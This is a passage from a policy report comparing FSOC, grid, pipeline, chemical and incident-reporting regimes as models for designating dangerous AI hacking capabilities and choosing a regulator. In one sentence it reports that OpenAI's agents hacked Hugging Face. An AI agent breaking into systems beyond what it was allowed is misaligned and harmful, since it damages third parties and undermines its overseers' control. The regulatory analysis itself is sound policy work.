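| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC lifted it |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A federal judge overturned it |

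FSOC has designated no other nonbank company under section 113. Designated companies are usually called systemically important financial institutions, or SIFIs, as in the title of Regulation Tomorrow's *The last SIFI falls* (2018).

GE Capital's case is the best example of the system working. FSOC had worried about the company's dependence on short-term borrowing and its leading position in several funding markets. GE Capital then cut its assets by 52%, from $549 billion to $265 billion, and largely stopped lending to consumers. Jacob Lew, then Treasury secretary, called designation "a two-way process" in U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Announces Rescission of Nonbank Financial Company Designation* (2016).

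AIG had also shrunk, selling nearly $100 billion of assets, but FSOC's membership had changed after the 2016 election. The heads of the deposit insurer, the consumer finance bureau and the housing finance agency all voted to keep the designation, according to Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017). The free-market Cato Institute's *AIG ruling highlights too big fail opaqueness* called FSOC's process a "black box" and said it had given little explanation for ending AIG's designation. That criticism is harder to sustain given FSOC's 68-page explanation, whose analysis impressed Dechert.

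MetLife was the only one of the four to win in court. FSOC told MetLife in July 2013 that it was considering the company for designation. Over the next year, council staff met the company's representatives twelve times, and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages. FSOC voted nine to one for a proposed designation in September 2014, held a hearing in November and voted nine to one again in December.

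In March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer overturned the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016), finding that FSOC had departed from two definitions in its own guidance. The guidance required FSOC to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but FSOC assumed that MetLife was in distress and considered what would follow. The guidance also defined a threat to financial stability as one severe enough to do significant damage to the wider economy. FSOC described how losses could spread but did not estimate whether they would do that much damage.

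An agency can change its interpretation if it explains why, but FSOC insisted that it had changed nothing. Collyer called the process "fatally flawed", according to American Banker's *Damning ruling against FSOC could cripple council*. Courthouse News' *MetLife Escapes 'Too Big to Fail' Designation* reports that she also faulted FSOC for ignoring what designation would cost MetLife. The Obama administration appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court decided whether FSOC had to consider costs.

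An authority that designates AI capabilities would be more prone to this kind of mistake than FSOC was, because it would have to revise its tests every few months. Each revision would give a developer a chance to argue that officials had quietly moved the threshold. The authority should publish a short explanation whenever it changes which abilities it tests for or the pass mark. Congress can settle the argument over costs by stating in the statute whether they count.

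FSOC's designation process would be too slow for AI. FSOC took 17 months from its first notice to MetLife to its final vote. A designation that slow would probably come after open and foreign models had caught up. An AI authority would often need to act first and hold the hearing soon afterwards, which FSOC can do only in emergencies.

### Designation as a threat

Schwarcz and Zaring think FSOC designation works mainly by deterring companies that have not been designated. These companies avoid risky strategies because they do not want the Federal Reserve as a supervisor, and other regulators tighten their own rules because they do not want it to take over part of their work. Critics usually assume that FSOC's job is to identify every dangerous company accurately, which Schwarcz and Zaring think is impossible.

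The best evidence comes from how companies and investors behaved. MetLife's shares rose about 5% when Collyer's decision came out, and Prudential's rose 1.6%, which suggests investors thought designation was expensive. Before the ruling, MetLife had announced plans to separate much of its U.S. retail business, partly hoping to escape designation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also adopted new rules for money market funds after pressure from FSOC.

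These reactions show that designation was costly, but they are weaker evidence that it made the financial system safer. GE also had business reasons to leave lending. Still, at least three of the four companies seriously considered restructuring to avoid designation, and a voluntary scheme would probably not have produced that response.

Schwarcz and Zaring defend even the vagueness of the standard, because a company that knows exactly where the line is can stay just below it and take the same risk in another form. For example, some insurers moved liabilities to lightly regulated affiliates, and FSOC could count this against them without first writing a rule on the practice. But a vague standard also makes honest companies guess where the line is. AIG's managers told investors who wanted to break up the company that doing so might not end its designation, and nobody outside FSOC could say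 whether they were right.

The Dodd-Frank Act never defines a "threat to the financial stability of the United States", and the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has changed its interpretation with the administration. In 2019 FSOC read the phrase as a threat of "severe damage" to the economy. In 2023 it lowered the threshold to events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity. According to the Federal Register (2026), FSOC proposed in March to return to "severe damage".

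The 2026 proposal would also make designation a last resort. FSOC would first ask existing regulators to deal with a risky activity wherever it occurred. If that failed, FSOC could designate a company only after assessing how likely it was to get into financial distress, and only if the expected benefits justified the costs. The company or its regulators would generally have 180 days to fix the problem first. FSOC acknowledges in the Federal Register notice that these steps could delay action when designation would have worked better.

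FSOC was still finalising the guidance in July. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), the official account of its next meeting, does not mention the guidance, so the 2023 version probably still applies. On February 9 the House passed a bill that would require FSOC to work with a company and its main regulator before designating the company, according to Rep. Bill Foster's office (*Rep. Foster's Bipartisan FSOC Improvement Act Passes House*, 2026). In August LegiScan's *Bill Texts* still listed the bill in a Senate committee.

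Jeffrey Dinwoodie, a lawyer who worked at the Treasury in Trump's first term, argues that regulators should look at activities before individual companies. In *Written Statement of Jeffrey T. Dinwoodie* (2024), he says that a rule for one company distorts competition and that the Federal Reserve has no real expertise in businesses such as asset management. The competition argument also favours designating an AI capability instead of its developer, since rival companies may reach the same capability only months apart.

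The threat of designation also weakens if regulators never act on it. CIGFO, a group of inspectors general, found in its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that FSOC's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC said there had been no company to consider. The inspectors accepted that other committees were watching for risks and suggested changing the charter.

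AI developers experienced something like regulation by threat in June, when OpenAI limited a launch soon after Anthropic's shutdown. But Schwarcz and Zaring defend threats that lead to a vote by several regulators, written reasons and court review, whereas the letter to Anthropic came from a single department and gave little explanation.

Developers also have fewer ways to remove the danger. GE Capital could sell a lending business, but a developer cannot sell a model's hacking skill, though it can add safeguards, vet its customers or delay the release. A period for fixing problems would therefore have to be much shorter than FSOC's proposed 180 days and depend on safeguards that an outside tester could check.

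### Payment and clearing utilities

Title VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act gives FSOC a second designation power, which has caused far less trouble. It covers financial market utilities, the systems that banks and traders use to transfer money and complete trades. Many are clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and pay one side if the other defaults. FSOC can designate a utility by the same two-thirds vote if its failure could spread serious credit or cash problems and threaten the financial system.

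FSOC designated eight utilities in July 2012, and all eight designations were still in place when Dinwoodie testified in January 2024. The utilities include the operator of CHIPS, a payment system that moves well over $1 trillion a day between banks, and the Options Clearing Corporation, which clears all options traded on U.S. exchanges. None appears to have sued.

Title VIII has probably lasted for several reasons. The category is narrow, and a utility's importance is easy to see. If the only clearing house for listed options stopped working, traders could not switch to another. Designation gave MetLife an unfamiliar supervisor, but the SEC, the Federal Reserve or the derivatives regulator already oversaw the utilities. A designated utility can also get an account at the Federal Reserve and, in unusual circumstances, emergency loans.

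Congress could copy that mix of burdens and benefits. A developer that accepted duties after designation might get faster government testing and stronger legal protection for sharing results with other companies.

Title VIII also has the closest financial equivalent to pre-release review. A designated utility must give its supervisor 60 days' notice of any change that could materially affect its risks. The supervisor can object, or take another 60 days if the change is novel or complex. If the supervisor does not object in that time, the utility can go ahead. In an emergency, it can make the change at once but must report it within 24 hours. An AI law could use the same structure with shorter periods.

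### Banks' technology suppliers

Banks buy much of their technology from other companies, so a supervisor that examined only banks would miss many of the weak points. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 addresses this by letting federal supervisors examine certain services that a supplier performs for a bank, such as bookkeeping or data processing, as though the bank were performing them on its own premises. Supervisors don't have to designate the supplier or find that it is dangerous. A supplier can dispute the examiners' findings, but there is little it can challenge in court unless an agency issues a formal order.

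The banking agencies jointly examine the largest suppliers and share the reports with client banks. This is valuable because one examination can cover software that hundreds of small banks use. In August the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told examiners to focus on material financial risks, according to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026). If examiners follow this instruction narrowly, the examinations could become less useful for cyber risks, because a flaw in a supplier's software may not look like a financial risk until somebody exploits it.

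The act would only partly help with AI. If a bank paid a developer to run a bookkeeping model, supervisors could probably examine that service. But they could not use the act to test whether the same model could break into banks, because an attacker who uses the model has no contract with the bank, and the developer may not have one either.

### The 36-hour rule

The federal banking agencies adopted their computer incident rule in November 2021, and banks had to comply from May 2022. A bank must tell its main federal regulator about an incident that has seriously disrupted its services or is reasonably likely to do so. The rule also covers incidents that threaten a major line of business or the country's financial stability.

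The bank must notify the regulator within 36 hours of determining that an incident is this serious, even if the attack began earlier. Suppose hackers get in at 9 a.m. Monday, and the bank concludes at 3 p.m. Tuesday that many customers will be unable to make payments. The bank then has until 3 a.m. Thursday. A phone call or email is enough, and the bank does not need to know the cause.

The rule also requires suppliers to tell each affected bank as soon as possible when an incident has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, a service for four hours or more. The bank can then decide whether it needs to notify its regulator.

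Most of this would suit a duty to report AI test results. The definition of a reportable event would need more work, because a bank can see that its payments have stopped, whereas a developer may disagree with its own testers about whether a model has crossed a threshold. The reporting deadline should therefore run from when a registered test produces a score above the published threshold, not from when managers accept the result.

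### The EU's critical technology providers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, goes further than the Bank Service Company Act by having the EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate individual suppliers. They consider how many financial firms rely on a supplier, how important those firms are, whether they use it for critical work and how easily they could switch to another.

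A provider has six weeks to respond in writing to a proposed designation. In November 2025 the authorities published their first list, which had 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company can challenge its designation in the EU's courts, and a company not on the list can ask to be added.

One of the three authorities then leads oversight of each designated provider. It can demand information, inspect the provider's premises and recommend changes. A provider that refuses information or an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue, for up to six months. For a company with annual revenue of €36.5 billion, that would be up to €1 million a day. The recommendations are not binding, but the provider has 60 days to say that it will follow them or explain why it won't. As a last resort, national supervisors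 can make banks suspend or stop using the provider.

The EU can therefore put pressure on a foreign technology company through its customers. Financial firms can keep using a designated provider from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary there within a year. Congress could use the same approach for foreign AI developers that might otherwise ignore U.S. fines. The approach would not work for models that people can download and run without the developer's help.

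The EU regime also deals with a different danger from the one Mythos Preview raised. Its authorities assess what would happen to banks if a provider stopped working. An AI developer might qualify if enough banks depended on its model, but a new developer with no bank customers could build a powerful hacking tool without meeting any of the criteria.

### How FINRA makes and enforces rules

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body that regulates more than 3,000 U.S. brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under government supervision, in this case by the SEC. Firms' fees pay for most of its work. Federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join, so a firm cannot avoid the rules by giving up its membership and staying in business.

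FINRA usually begins a new rule by consulting its members and the public. It then files the proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and decides whether it is consistent with securities law. The SEC normally has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or begin a longer review, and the whole process can take up to 240 days. Some minor rules take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself.

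Enforcement has more stages:

1. FINRA examiners inspect a firm or investigate a complaint. Firms and their staff must answer questions and hand over records.
2. FINRA's enforcement staff bring a case, unless the firm settles.
3. A panel made up of a FINRA hearing officer and, usually, two people from the industry hears the evidence. It can fine, suspend or expel the firm.
4. The losing side can appeal to a FINRA council.
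5. The firm can then appeal to the SEC, and after that to a federal appeals court.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA, because it is private, probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A FINRA-like AI body would have to respect the same limit. A private assessor could report that a model was dangerous, but a government official should decide whether to stop it. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach by having an IVO refer urgent cases to the commerce secretary.

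FINRA's main advantage is its knowledge of the industry, though the main objection to it is that it is too close to the firms it oversees. It has thousands of members, so no single firm dominates it. An AI body with half a dozen large members would find it much harder to stay independent of them.

### What an AI regulator would lack

The financial schemes mostly guard against a company failing. FSOC asked what would happen if MetLife ran short of money, and the EU authorities ask what would happen if a cloud provider went down. A dangerous AI model can cause harm while its developer is profitable and operating normally. Capital requirements and plans for orderly bankruptcy would not prevent that harm, so an AI regulator could copy FSOC's procedures but would need to impose different duties.

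An AI regulator would also start with much shorter records. Examiners have visited large banks for decades and can compare a bank with its own past and with its competitors. CAISI has far fewer past evaluations, and developers replace their models every few months. But a long record does not guarantee that supervisors will prevent a failure. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

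Ratings can also change when the grading system does. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve rated about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets as well managed, a sharp rise from 2024. Some banks may have improved, but the new review system makes it hard to tell how many. An AI regulator that changed its tests would have the same problem, so it should run both the old and new tests on at least a few models for comparison.

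The lack of measurable exposures is a more serious problem. A bank reports what it owes, what others owe it and how much capital it has to absorb losses. A supervisor can add up those figures in dollars, even if the consequences of a failure remain uncertain, as they did with MetLife. Hacking tests have no comparable unit, so a model that solves 70% of the tasks is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that solves 35%, and neither score measures how many hospitals an attacker could shut down. A regulator could partly fill the gap by counting exposed systems and measuring how long their owners take to patch them.

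Banks also need a charter and, in practice, deposit insurance to operate. Regulators can take either away, so bankers rarely ignore an order. AI developers need no federal licence, and the FRONTIER Act would license only the IVOs that assess them. The Act's emergency orders would partly make up for the lack of a developer licence to revoke. An order against one model would be easier to use than withdrawing a charter, because the company could keep selling its other products.

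An AI regulator could still use much of the process developed for financial regulation. FSOC's written reasons, hearings and regular reviews are not specific to finance. A vote by several officials would also be a useful check on a decision that Executive Order 14409 leaves to the NSA's director, provided the group was small enough to decide within days. Rules for suppliers could cover the software companies that small banks depend on, and the 36-hour rule shows that regulators can make a short first notice mandatory.

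Designating companies can be fairly cheap, too. FSOC's approved budget for fiscal year 2027 is $9.3 million, less than CAISI's $15 million. But FSOC relies on data and staff from its member agencies, and it leaves supervision to the Federal Reserve. An AI regulator would also need to pay for testers and examiners, because no existing agency has years of experience supervising AI that it could draw on.

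## Precedents in critical-infrastructure regulation

Outside finance, the electric grid has the most complete set of binding security rules in American infrastructure. Congress created the system in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The industry's voluntary standards had not prevented it. One cause was the failure of alarm software in an Ohio control room, which the operators did not notice.

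### How the grid makes and enforces its rules

Under Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry non-profit, drafts standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent government agency, decides whether they become binding. FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it cannot write a standard itself. It must also give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. The Securities and Exchange Commission has more control over the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, whose rules it can change directly.

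Engineers from the utilities sit on NERC's drafting teams, and the industry votes on each draft. A standard needs a two-thirds majority, weighted by type of company, before NERC's board can send it to FERC.

FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region* describes how six regional bodies audit utilities and assess the risk from each violation. NERC can then impose a fine, which takes effect no sooner than 31 days after NERC notifies FERC. FERC can change the fine or bring its own case, even against a company that is only about to break a standard. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. In 2019 one utility agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of the security standards.

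Section 215 covers large power plants and the high-voltage network. It leaves local distribution to the states and does not apply in Alaska or Hawaii.

### High, medium and low impact

Each utility uses published criteria to sort its own computer systems into three tiers and reviews the result at least every 15 months. A system is included only if its failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes.

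| Tier | Typical systems | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High | Systems at the largest control centres, such as those coordinating the grid across a region | Background checks, staff training, network and physical barriers, patch reviews, recovery plans, and a live search for weaknesses at least every three years |
| Medium | Shared controls at a site with 1,500 megawatts or more of generation; systems at 500-kilovolt substations | Most of the same duties, with fewer for systems that have no outside connection |
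| Low | Other systems that could affect the high-voltage grid | A security plan covering staff awareness, physical and network access, suppliers' remote access, portable devices and incident response |

The criteria are clear because they use megawatts and kilovolts, which are easy to measure. An operator can tell which tier applies without asking a regulator, and an auditor can check the classification.

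The tiers mostly measure the damage from losing one site, so they can miss a weakness shared by many. Suppose ten companies each run an 800-megawatt plant with the same brand of controller and no shared control centre. Each plant would normally be low impact. If an AI model found a flaw in that controller, an attacker might shut down all ten, or 8,000 megawatts, more than five times the medium threshold for a single site. NERC has since drafted stricter low-impact rules because of the risk of coordinated attacks. A designating authority could tell NERC which equipment a new capability works against, which the tiers alone would not show.

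### How long a standard takes

In January 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write a standard on watching for intruders already inside a utility's network. The order followed the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which Russian intelligence hid malicious code in a widely used software update. FERC approved the standard in June 2025. Control centres have until October 2028 to comply, more than five and a half years after FERC's 2023 order, and other covered sites have until October 2030.

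FERC found early on that NERC had ignored some of its directives or been too slow in carrying them out, according to *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC*, a 2010 Energy Law Journal article by a lawyer who had represented utilities. Some of the delay is useful because utilities have to buy, test and install equipment without causing a blackout, but five years is far too long for AI models.

NERC also issues alerts, which are faster. Higher-level alerts require utilities to report what they have done about the problem, although they don't have to take the steps NERC recommends. An AI authority could issue similar alerts when it designates a capability. Mandatory replies would at least show which operators had received the warning and which were still exposed.

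### The energy secretary's emergency powers

Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, lets the energy secretary order protective measures within hours, without notice or a hearing. The president must first find in writing that a grid security emergency exists, such as a current or imminent cyberattack. The U.S. Code text limits an order to 15 days and requires a new presidential finding for each renewal.

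The section also lets companies that receive an order recover reasonable costs that they cannot pass on through normal prices, and their key staff can get temporary access to classified information. The companies are not liable for breaking other grid rules in order to comply, unless they are grossly negligent. These terms would suit a utility that had to disconnect equipment because of a newly designated AI capability.

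However, the secretary could not use section 215A to stop an AI model, because the department's rules limit orders to NERC, the regional bodies, and the owners, users and operators of important electric equipment. The government might also struggle to show that an attack was imminent if its only evidence was that a model could carry one out.

No president appears to have declared a grid security emergency, so the power is untested. Congress wanted procedures for such an emergency by mid-2016, but the department did not publish them until January 2018 (Federal Register, 2018).

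Administrations have far more often used an older power, section 202(c), which lets the energy secretary order temporary changes in how the grid runs. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events that led to such orders between 2000 and October 1, 2026, 23 of them weather-related. Starting in May 2025, the Energy Department also used section 202(c) to keep ageing power plants open, although the grid operators do not appear to have asked for this, and it repeatedly renewed those orders. In September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an order for a Michigan coal plant, holding that planned retirements were not the kind of immediate risk the law covers.

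That ruling, which came about 16 months after the first orders, is a warning for the FRONTIER Act, under which the commerce secretary could keep renewing a 90-day order by making new findings. Section 215A's shorter limit and separate presidential finding protect better against an endless emergency.

### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

Before 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) relied on voluntary security guidelines for pipelines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2018 that the TSA's pipeline security branch had only six staff and had been down to one in 2014.

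On May 7, 2021, ransomware hit the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. The attackers got in with the password to an old remote-access account that did not require a second form of identification. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and shut the pipeline for five days, and gas stations in several states ran out of fuel.

The TSA already had statutory power to issue security directives without public comment when it needed to act immediately. A directive can last beyond 90 days only if a board of senior officials ratifies it. The first directive, issued on May 27, less than three weeks after the attack, required operators of critical pipelines to report incidents to CISA, name a security coordinator and check their defences for gaps. Operators initially had 12 hours to report an incident. The version described in Mondaq's legal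 overview allows 24 hours, a limit the TSA later applied to railways too.

A second directive, issued in July 2021, caused more trouble because it set detailed technical requirements, many of them better suited to office computers than to machines that run pumps and valves. Operators objected that some of the changes could interrupt the flow of fuel. In July 2022 the TSA replaced most of these requirements with results that operators had to achieve. For example, an operator had to separate its networks so that the pipeline could keep running if hackers got into the office network. Each operator proposed a plan with its own methods, and the TSA reviewed the plan and checked whether the operator followed it.

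In an essay in Notice & Comment, Shah attributes the two years of revisions to the TSA acting without enough procedure. That is partly right, because a few weeks of consultation might have caught the worst mistakes in the second directive. But the first directive was short and mostly sound, and waiting for a full rule would have left pipelines with voluntary guidelines for years. The TSA did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024 and does not appear to have finished one.

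An AI authority could likewise quickly issue a short order requiring developers to report, name a contact and protect the model, then consult them before imposing technical requirements. The TSA's second attempt suggests that those requirements should specify a result that an outside tester can check, because developers' safeguards change too quickly for a regulator to prescribe each one.

### The 2022 incident-reporting law

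SolarWinds and Colonial also increased the pressure for a reporting law covering every sector, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022. Companies will have to tell CISA about a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Neither duty applies until CISA's final rule takes effect.

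CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022* (2024) summarises the proposed version. It would cover any organisation in the 16 critical-infrastructure sectors that is too large to count as a small business. Smaller ones would also have to report if they met a test for their sector, including:

- electricity companies that already report incidents to NERC or the Energy Department
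- water systems serving more than 3,300 people
- large hospitals, and the small rural ones that the government calls critical access hospitals
- makers of critical software or industrial control equipment

CISA estimated that its proposed incident-reporting rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. Large AI developers would probably be among them, as technology companies or federal suppliers. But they would have to report only incidents they experienced themselves, not a test showing that a model could break into power stations. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the duty to report the break-in would have fallen mainly on Hugging Face, if the rule covered that company.

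If CISA thinks a company has hidden an incident, it can first ask for information and then, after at least 72 hours, issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, the Justice Department can take it to court. CISA cannot take these steps against state or local governments, which run many water systems.

The law protects companies that report without a subpoena. Nobody can sue them for submitting a report or use the report as evidence in a trial, and regulators generally cannot use information that came only from the report to regulate them. These protections don't cover anything companies hand over under a subpoena. An AI disclosure law could copy these protections to give worried companies a reason to report early.

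### Why the reporting rule is late

CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and had until October 2025 to finish it. It delayed the rule to May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025). CISA then planned public meetings for March and April 2026, but a lapse in Homeland Security's funding stopped them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). CISA held the meetings in June and aimed to publish in September.

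CISA sent the rule to the White House on October 1 for a review that can take up to 90 days, until December 30. It was still there on November 10, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, and there is no sign that CISA had published it by early December. The draft is not public, so companies do not know how much CISA has changed, as the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

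The main disputes are over who must report and how often. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes calls to drop the size test and warnings that a broad definition of an incident would flood CISA with trivial reports. Some participants also worried that CISA would collect details of companies' systems and unfixed flaws in one place, a danger critics also see in Gold Eagle.

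Companies already face many similar duties, with Mondaq citing 54 federal incident-reporting regimes. A listed power company might have to notify the industry's information-sharing centre and CISA within an hour under the grid standards, then tell investors within four business days of deciding the incident was material. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* reports that a GAO panel heard a complaint this year about the number of reporting duties utilities face.

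CIRCIA, the 2022 incident-reporting law, lets one report serve for two agencies if the contents and deadlines are similar enough and the agencies have agreed to share. The proposed rule named no existing regime that qualified. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that officials had paid "a lot of attention" to fitting the final rule to existing ones, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Once the rule takes effect, agencies will also have to pass incident reports to CISA within 24 hours, according to CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA)*.

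Congress left the hardest questions to CISA, and nearly five years after the law passed, its main duties have still not taken effect. An AI law could avoid some of this delay by writing a basic duty into the statute. A handful of developers could then start sending short notices on a fixed date, even if the detailed rules came later.

### Lists of the most important infrastructure

Several administrations have tried to list the infrastructure whose failure would do the most harm. Executive Order 13636, which President Obama signed in February 2013, required Homeland Security to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could reasonably cause catastrophic regional or national damage. Officials notified owners confidentially, and owners could ask them to reconsider a listing. The order barred officials from listing commercial technology products, so they probably could not have listed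 AI models.

Listing gave owners better access to threat information and federal help but imposed no new security duties. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, the predecessor of CSC 2.0, proposed a law that would require the most important companies to meet security standards and give them intelligence support and some protection from lawsuits in return. Congress considered versions of the idea but did not enact it.

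President Biden's National Security Memorandum 22, from April 2024, told CISA to keep a non-public list of "systemically important entities" and use it to decide who gets federal help first. Being listed creates no duty by itself. The memorandum also pushed sector agencies to set minimum security requirements, but a memorandum, like an executive order, gives agencies no new powers. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates its legal effect in describing it as empowering those agencies to define and enforce requirements.

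President Trump ordered a review of the memorandum in March 2025 to focus policy on the most serious risks. No replacement appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the memorandum probably remains current policy.

Lists also go out of date. GAO examined a separate federal list of critical sites in 2022 and found that no more than 14 of 56 states and territories had sent updates in any year since 2017. All ten infrastructure representatives it interviewed doubted that the list was useful, partly because it did not reflect the threat from cyberattacks. A list of AI models would need updates every few weeks, much more often than a list of fixed sites such as dams and power plants.

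### Water: a new duty without clear authority

States already had to inspect the equipment and operation of public water systems every few years. In a short-lived memorandum issued in March 2023, the EPA reinterpreted that duty to include the cybersecurity of equipment used to produce safe water.

Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water associations joined them. They argued that the EPA had made a new rule without public comment and gone beyond its powers. The federal appeals court in St. Louis suspended the memorandum in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October, before the court had decided whether it was lawful.

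About six weeks later, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controller was connected to the internet and still had its default password. An inspection would have been a good way to find these weaknesses, although the EPA's memorandum might not have led to one in time.

The EPA's concern about water security was reasonable, but its legal authority to act on that concern was doubtful. The TSA issued far more demanding instructions without public comment, and they survived because Congress had given the agency an explicit emergency power. In 2024 GAO urged the EPA to work out whether it needed more authority and, if so, to ask Congress for it. An AI regulator that relied on an old statute could also fail for lack of clear legal authority, even if it was right about the danger.

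### Chemicals: a programme that expired

The chemical-facility security programme, which began in 2007, was a form of designation. Sites had to report holding more than a set amount of any of about 300 dangerous chemicals. CISA then assessed each site and placed those at high risk in one of four tiers. By 2023 there were about 3,200 high-risk sites. Each had to meet 18 security standards, including one on cybersecurity, with stricter expectations in the higher tiers. A site could leave the programme by getting rid of the chemical.

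Congress had given the programme an expiry date. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The programme lapsed on July 28, and CISA could no longer inspect sites' defences, check workers' names against the terrorist watch list or require sites to report their chemicals. Congress does not appear to have revived the programme since.

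The lapse also affected the incident-reporting rule, because CISA had planned to use the programme's list to decide which chemical companies must report. Its proposal therefore needed an alternative, based on sites that the EPA regulates to prevent chemical accidents.

The expiry date let one senator, Paul, end a programme that almost everyone supported. He has also held up a long renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law. For AI, Congress could let emergency orders and release restrictions expire while keeping the duty to report test results in force. During a political dispute, officials would still know which models had dangerous capabilities.

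### What would work for AI capabilities

The chemical programme is the closest model for deciding whom to regulate. It started with a dangerous property, set a threshold, and required the owner to report before officials assessed the risk. A developer could report a cyber-test result in the same way. A factory could leave the programme by removing its chlorine, but a developer would find it harder to leave a similar scheme because it cannot recall published weights.

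The grid's tiers would also work for AI models if officials based them on tested abilities and safeguards. Developers of models in the lowest tier might only have to report test results, while those in the highest would also need outside review and strict protection against theft. Developers could sort their own models first, as utilities sort their systems, because a regulator could check a sample. But the grid's 15-month review interval would be too slow for AI models.

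Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues point out that other infrastructure rules assume systems have clear boundaries that regulators can see and owners who can answer for them. Their interviews at 27 Australian infrastructure organisations suggest that AI already weakens that assumption, as only one reported no unauthorised use of AI tools. The interviewees were senior staff giving their own impressions, and they described everyday use of chatbots, not AI running safety-critical equipment. But if an operator does not know which AI tools its own staff use, a federal list of models and users would miss even more.

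The asset-based rules still suit the organisations that need protection. A pumping station stays in one place, has a known owner and may use the same controller for 20 years. Sector regulators could have operators record which common controllers and software they use, then search those records when a designated capability threatens a particular product. The records should stay with the operators or their sector regulators, because a single national database would help an attacker choose targets.

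## A new agency or an existing one

Good rules for designating AI capabilities could still fail if the wrong body administers them. CAISI tests models but has no power to regulate. The NSA has the strongest hacking expertise but works mostly in secret. A new agency would start with no staff and no established practices, good or bad. This year companies and officials have also proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for brokers.

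Seven criteria matter most for this job:

- technical skill, meaning staff who can draw out what a model can do and test its safeguards
- security clearances for the people who need to see secret benchmarks and intelligence
- legal power to make rules that bind developers
- independence from a White House that wants to help or punish a particular company
- speed of creation, from the day a law passes to the first binding decision
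- funding that doesn't vanish in a budget fight
- resistance to capture, which happens when an industry steers its regulator through money, jobs or superior knowledge

No option does well on all the criteria, partly because the criteria conflict. For example, fees from developers make a regulator less dependent on Congress, but may make it more reluctant to upset the companies that fund it.

### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

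In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could stop a president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without a good reason, such as neglect of duty. Congress gave similar protection to many later commissions. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without alleging misconduct, and she sued.

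Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, following the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, concludes that formal independence is therefore no longer a reason to prefer one agency over another.

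Suppose a five-member commission is about to designate a model from a company close to the president. Before June, the members could have voted knowing their jobs were safe, but now the president can dismiss two of them the day before the vote. A commission still has some advantages over a single official, because its members vote on the record, dissenters can publish their reasons, and the Senate must confirm replacements. These safeguards make interference slower and more visible, but they don't prevent it. A vote by several agency heads, as at FSOC, has the same weakness, since the president can remove nearly all of them.

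The ruling therefore makes other checks more important. A court can still overturn a designation made without evidence, and a published threshold lets outsiders notice when officials treat two similar models differently. Congress can write both judicial review and a published threshold into a statute, whichever agency it chooses.

### Four homes in the 2024 Senate framework

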